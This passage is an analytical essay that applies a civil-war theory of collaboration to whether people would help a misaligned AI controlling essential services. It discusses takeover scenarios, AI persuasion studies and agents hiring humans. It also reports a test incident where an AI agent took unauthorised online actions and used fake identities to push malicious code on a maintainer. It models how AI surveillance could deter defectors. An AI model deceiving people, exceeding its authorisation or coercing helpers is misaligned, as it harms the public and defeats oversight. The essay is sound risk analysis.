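Paying zakat, buying a SIM card and taking a passport are collaboration in the neutral sense, because they give an armed side money, information or a claim to rule. They are mostly acts of compliance, which the ruling side demands from everyone and people can do without wanting it to win. Passing on a notary's records, reporting a neighbour or joining a militia is active help, because it gives the armed side something it could not get just by closing an office or cutting a connection.

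In both cases, the evidence of compliance is much stronger than the evidence of active help. Al-Shabaab's bank accounts and Russia's passport figures suggest that many people complied, even if officials inflated the passport figures. The known examples of active help in Mogadishu involve a few well-placed people. A handful of notaries was enough because each knew the affairs of many clients. An armed side that controls services may therefore need fewer willing helpers than one that has to ask villagers who their neighbours are.

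Ukraine draws a similar line in law. It says that it will not prosecute people who were forced to take a Russian passport and that they remain Ukrainian citizens, but it has tried people for working in the occupation's police and administration. In *Why do Ukrainians living under occupation obtain Russian passports?*, written for the human rights outlet ZMINA, Myrnyi (2026) also argues that taking a passport is not a betrayal of Ukraine. The line is harder to apply to a man who took the passport to keep his job and then received a summons from the Russian army, because taking it could lead to him fighting Ukrainian soldiers.

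## Would people cooperate with a misaligned AI that ran essential services?

Russia needed soldiers to control Kherson's phones and payments, but a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers never intended, might run the same services without them. Since 2022, several writers have argued that people would help such a system, or would come to depend on it so heavily that their loyalty would hardly matter.

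People could help an AI unwittingly. A courier might deliver a parcel for an AI and assume that the sender is a person. People could also comply, as in occupied Ukraine, by doing what the provider of a service requires so that they can keep receiving it. Or they could help knowingly, as when a guard opens a locked door for an AI that he knows is hostile. Kalyvas wrote mostly about compliance and knowing help, because villagers usually knew which armed men they were feeding. Unwitting help could matter much more with an AI.

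### Who expects people to help

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could overthrow humanity if they joined forces in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. Using a forecast of computing costs, he estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. But the copies would have no bodies, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail and threats, or by sincerely telling people that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better.

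In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that requires no plot. They argue that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and a state that taxed AI profits instead of workers would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that did not. People might remain prosperous while losing influence, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

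This scenario does not require any single AI system to be misaligned. In the civil wars, armed groups held back from harming civilians partly because they needed food, information and silence from them. People would lose that protection in an economy that needed nobody's work, because they would have little to withhold.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong. If economies and states decayed, chip factories and power stations might decay with them, and AI systems would lose the equipment they run on.

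In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, senior American officials talk to a misaligned AI called Agent-5 for hours every day. They come to feel that losing it would be like working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. By mid-2028 they almost always accept its recommendations. Workers who have lost their jobs move to special zones, where they are paid very well to build factories while the AI directs every detail through their phones and glasses. Others live on a generous basic income. People trust the AI more each week that it does nothing treacherous. In 2030 its successor kills nearly everyone.

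In the scenario, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics. The plot deliberately does not assume that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and it would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical lobbyist. Its main advantages are that it gives excellent advice and that officials already want to believe it is safe. Most of the cooperation is therefore unwitting, in that people know they are working with an AI but not what it is trying to achieve.

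None of these works uses research on how civilians behave in civil wars. Karnofsky mentions civil war, but he compares the AIs to the rebelling population, which avoids doomed attacks and waits for a chance to rise together. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for AI risk, mentions that Pizarro exploited a civil war among the Incas, but it focuses on how a small force conquered an empire. Applying Kalyvas's model to cooperation with an AI is therefore an inference from his work, and nobody has tested it.

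### Paying people for tasks

An AI system can already offer strangers money to do things it cannot do itself. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hire people. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February, which had attracted 50,953 applications. The median pay, excluding two joke listings, was $25 per worker.

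Software had posted 99 of the tasks, or about a third, through channels designed for programs. A person can use the same channels, so this does not show that an AI decided to hire anyone. The best evidence that agents acted on their own is only suggestive. One account named after a coding assistant posted parts of a larger job, and another arranged an urgent delivery. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind either account.

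Workers could not tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came from software. People who register on a site with this name presumably accept that they may be working for a machine, but they see only the description of a single task, not its purpose. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 tasks as likely abuse, such as fraud or impersonation, and only one of those was a false alarm. At least some of the abusive tasks came from ordinary human fraudsters.

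The number of applications probably overstates how much work people did. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker being hired. One of the researchers tried a harmless task, following an Instagram page, and sent in proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes through people it hires. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent splits it into tasks for different workers, which spreads responsibility along the chain. By contrast, a villager who carried food to guerrillas knew roughly what he was supporting and what he was risking. A worker who does not know what a task is for cannot weigh the risks, so who controls the area where he lives has little effect on his decision.

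### Persuading people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments in Britain with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

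AI systems persuaded people more than every group of humans they were compared with. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, by 4.6. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human speed and message length did. The advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims the AI made, which was about 37 per conversation and only about 12 when it was limited. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling which were false.

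In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 points more.

When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation with a stranger and could donate at most £1. An AI that people talked to every day might sustain its effect, but the experiments did not test that.

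It is also uncertain how much knowing about people's private lives would help an AI persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a later, larger one found only small gains. If the larger study is right, reading everyone's bank statements might not make an AI much more persuasive, though the AI could find out much more about what people had done.

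Changing people's minds is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the AI models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures it gained came mainly from existing supporters.

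The lack of a link between opinions and signatures may be partly noise, since each experiment compared only a few groups (15 in one and 8 in the other). Even so, it fits the distinction between what people prefer and what they do. It suggests that a hostile AI would find it easier to mobilise people who already agreed with a cause it claimed to support than to win over its opponents. Surveys asking people whether they would side with an AI would measure attitudes, so they would be a weak guide to behaviour. The figure in *AI 2027* that 10 percent of Americans consider an AI a close friend is fictional, not a survey result.

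### Pressing a stranger for help

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate people who had no reason to help it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was running two cybersecurity challenges in which agents had internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 online actions that the testers had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

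In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who first raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He argued online with two accounts without realising that an AI was behind both, and told Reuters that their replies made him doubt his conclusions. He then tested the code again, partly with the help of Claude, an AI system made by the same company as Mythos 5, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code.

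*UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and that the institute stresses the public does not normally get the models in this form. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but it was still trying to complete the challenge and wrongly believed that the project would help. In a technical report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

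The agent in this case had no control over anyone. It could not freeze the maintainer's bank account or cut off his phone, so he lost nothing by refusing. The case is one example of deception working against two attentive people, and it gives little evidence of what they would have done if the agent could have punished them.

### The case for the comparison

The ruler's identity has no special importance in Kalyvas's argument. Anti-communist villagers in Greece helped communist guerrillas when the guerrillas were stronger locally, and Mogadishu businesses pay tax to insurgents many of them fear. If people obey rulers they dislike in order to stay safe, they might also obey a ruler that is not human.

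An AI that ran essential services could get by with most people just paying their bills and leaving it alone, plus a few engineers and officials who did more to help it, like the notaries who helped al-Shabaab in Mogadishu.

The table lists what an AI would need for each of the seven ways control leads to collaboration in Kalyvas's model, next to the evidence above about what AI systems have done.

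| Path | What an AI would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | A way to hurt people who refuse and spare people who obey | An agent pressed a software maintainer but could not punish him |
| Shielding | Protection for its helpers from police, courts and armies | None in these studies |
| Recruitment by place of residence | Authority over jobs or duties in the places it serves | Software posted paid tasks, but workers chose whether to apply |
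| Belief that the ruler will last | Evidence that people cannot switch it off | Testers still decide whether the models in these studies run |
| Benefits | Money, jobs or services that it can give and take away | Software posted about a third of the tasks on one hiring site, though people may have been behind them |
| Monitoring | Records of payments, calls and movements, and the ability to spot defectors in them | An agent researched the people behind a software project |
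| By-products over time | Years of influence over what people read and believe | One conversation moved opinions by 12.9 points, which fell to 1.9 months later |

The evidence is strongest for benefits and monitoring, which also needed the fewest soldiers in Somalia and Ukraine. It is weakest for shielding and threats, which matter most in Kalyvas's account of why people stay loyal to a side under fire.

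### How monitoring could replace informers

Kalyvas's model treats defection as a gamble. In a simple form, a person defects when

g > p × L

Here g is what the person gains by defecting, L is what they lose if the ruling side punishes them, and p is the chance that it does. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose someone who wants to help the other side gains 5 by defecting and would lose 100 if killed.

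An armed group that rules a village learns about defectors mostly from their neighbours. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a neighbour notices a defector, a 10 percent chance that this neighbour denounces the person, and an 80 percent chance that the group acts on the denunciation. Then p is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 2.4 percent. The expected loss is 2.4, less than 5, so the person defects. If neighbours refuse to denounce anyone, p falls to zero.

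Suppose that an AI runs the town's phones and payments and is able to have people killed. There is a 50 percent chance that defecting leaves a record the AI can read, a 30 percent chance that the AI recognises what the record means, and an 80 percent chance that it acts. The chance of punishment, p, is then 12 percent, five times what it was before, even though nobody has denounced a neighbour. The expected loss is 12, which is enough to deter the person. Villagers who protected one another by keeping quiet made it hard for armies to learn what was happening, but their silence would give them much less protection from the AI.

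Computing power could also make this kind of watching easier. Armies rarely had enough men to patrol every village. The several hundred million AI copies in Karnofsky's estimate would be roughly enough to assign one to each US resident, although an AI would probably have other uses for them.

The deterrent in the example is weaker if the AI can only close a person's bank account and cut off their electricity. That loss might be 30, compared with 100 for death. The expected loss then falls to 3.6, and the person would again choose to defect. With a 12 percent chance of being caught, the punishment would have to be at least 42 percent as bad as death to deter them. Losing an account might come close to that for someone who needs dialysis, but not for someone with cash and relatives in the next town.

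Mistakes would weaken the deterrent too. The deterrent is the extra risk that defecting brings, so if the AI also punishes 8 percent of innocent people, that extra risk falls from 12 percentage points to 4. Even with a punishment as bad as death, the extra expected loss is 4, and the person defects. In a town of 1,000 people with ten defectors, the AI would punish about one defector and 79 innocent people. Armed groups that killed the wrong people could still frighten others, partly because nobody could be sure that the dead were innocent. People whose bank accounts were wrongly frozen would be alive to say they were innocent, and 79 of them would probably talk to each other.

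### What an AI without an army would lack

Electricity, phone and payment systems need people to repair lines, replace equipment and guard buildings. If those workers stopped cooperating, the AI would lose control of the services it relied on to make them cooperate. Armed groups face a milder version of this problem because they already have fighters before they take a village.

Karnofsky answers that AIs could acquire physical force. They might already operate drones and other military equipment, or make a deal with a government. *AI 2027* imagines a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace workers because AI is cheaper, so the system would gradually lose the people who could withhold their labour. The objection is therefore stronger now than it might be later. How soon it weakens depends largely on robots, which the persuasion and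 hiring studies do not measure.

Until then, a government would still have police and soldiers on the streets. Kalyvas (2012) argues in *A Theory of Irregular War II*, the chapter on control, that military resources generally outweigh the population's prewar preferences. That argument favours the government over a rogue AI. A power engineer choosing between an AI that might cut off his bank account and police who could arrest him would have good reason to obey the police. Al-Shabaab collects taxes in Mogadishu despite the government's forces there, but it has gunmen and holds territory outside the city.

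A hidden AI could get a lot of help from people who didn't know they were helping it, but it could not deter opposition in its own name, because people can fear a ruler only if they know that it exists and what it punishes. If it revealed itself, it could threaten people, but some of its helpers might stop working for it once they learned what it was. Kalyvas's model assumes that people know which side they are dealing with, so it is of little use for understanding unwitting helpers.

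### Whether there would be another side

Someone who defects needs a rival to defect to. If a misaligned AI had defeated every government, there would be nobody to inform or to offer protection. In the inequality, g would be close to zero, so even a small risk of punishment would keep people quiet. With g at 1, the village's 2.4 percent chance of punishment would already be enough to do that.

But without a rival, the AI would also lose its reason to treat people selectively, as the Mahdi Army's conduct in Baghdad suggests. Kalyvas's model covers neither a ruler without a rival nor one that means to kill everyone. The AI in the ending of *AI 2027* is the second kind, and people who had helped it for years die along with everyone else.

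Rivals could be other AI systems as well as governments. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the leading company has two competitors only a month behind it. People who distrusted one company's AI might then be able to turn to another. But competition would not necessarily protect them. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese AI recognises that Agent-5 is misaligned, and the two agree to support each other against humans instead of exposing each other.

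### Whether findings from villages apply

Kalyvas's best evidence comes from villages where people knew one another and armed men came and went. Whether a resident collaborated depended on which armed group would be there next week, what a neighbour might tell it and whether he could hide in the hills. An AI that ran services for a whole country would affect millions of strangers at once, many of whom could not tell a deliberate punishment from a technical fault.

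This difference could help people resist. If an AI cut off a city's electricity, everyone would have the same complaint at the same time, and nobody could restore the power by behaving well. Russia's bombing of Ukrainian power stations had that effect. An AI could avoid creating a shared complaint by punishing individuals, but it would have to identify them accurately, which raises the same problem of mistakes as the example of the 1,000-person town.

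An AI's control of essential services could also make resistance harder. The Colombian farmers who refused every armed group could meet in person, grow their own food and travel to talk to commanders. People whose wages, food deliveries and messages all went through one system would have more trouble organising without it. Kalyvas's evidence does not show which effect would be larger.

### People who would help knowingly

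Some people might help a hostile AI because they believed in it. Karnofsky answers the common objection that an AI victory might be fine, or even good, because AIs have rights too, but he gives no figures for how many people hold this view. In the civil wars, committed supporters were usually a small minority, but a few people with access to servers or power controls could do more harm than many people who only paid their bills.

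Others might help in return for a promise of better treatment later. An armed group's promises are somewhat credible because breaking them risks losing collaborators it still needs. An AI that was growing more powerful would need its helpers less each year, so it could break its promises with little consequence. Human allies have broken promises too. After the Americans left Iraq, the government found jobs for only some of the tribal fighters it had promised to employ.

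A technician would have no reason to accept the AI's offer if he expected it to end the way *AI 2027* does. If he thought the AI was benevolent, he might help willingly, but he would be wrong about what he was helping to bring about. His choice would be less informed than that of the tribes of Anbar, who had seen how al-Qaeda ruled before they turned against it.
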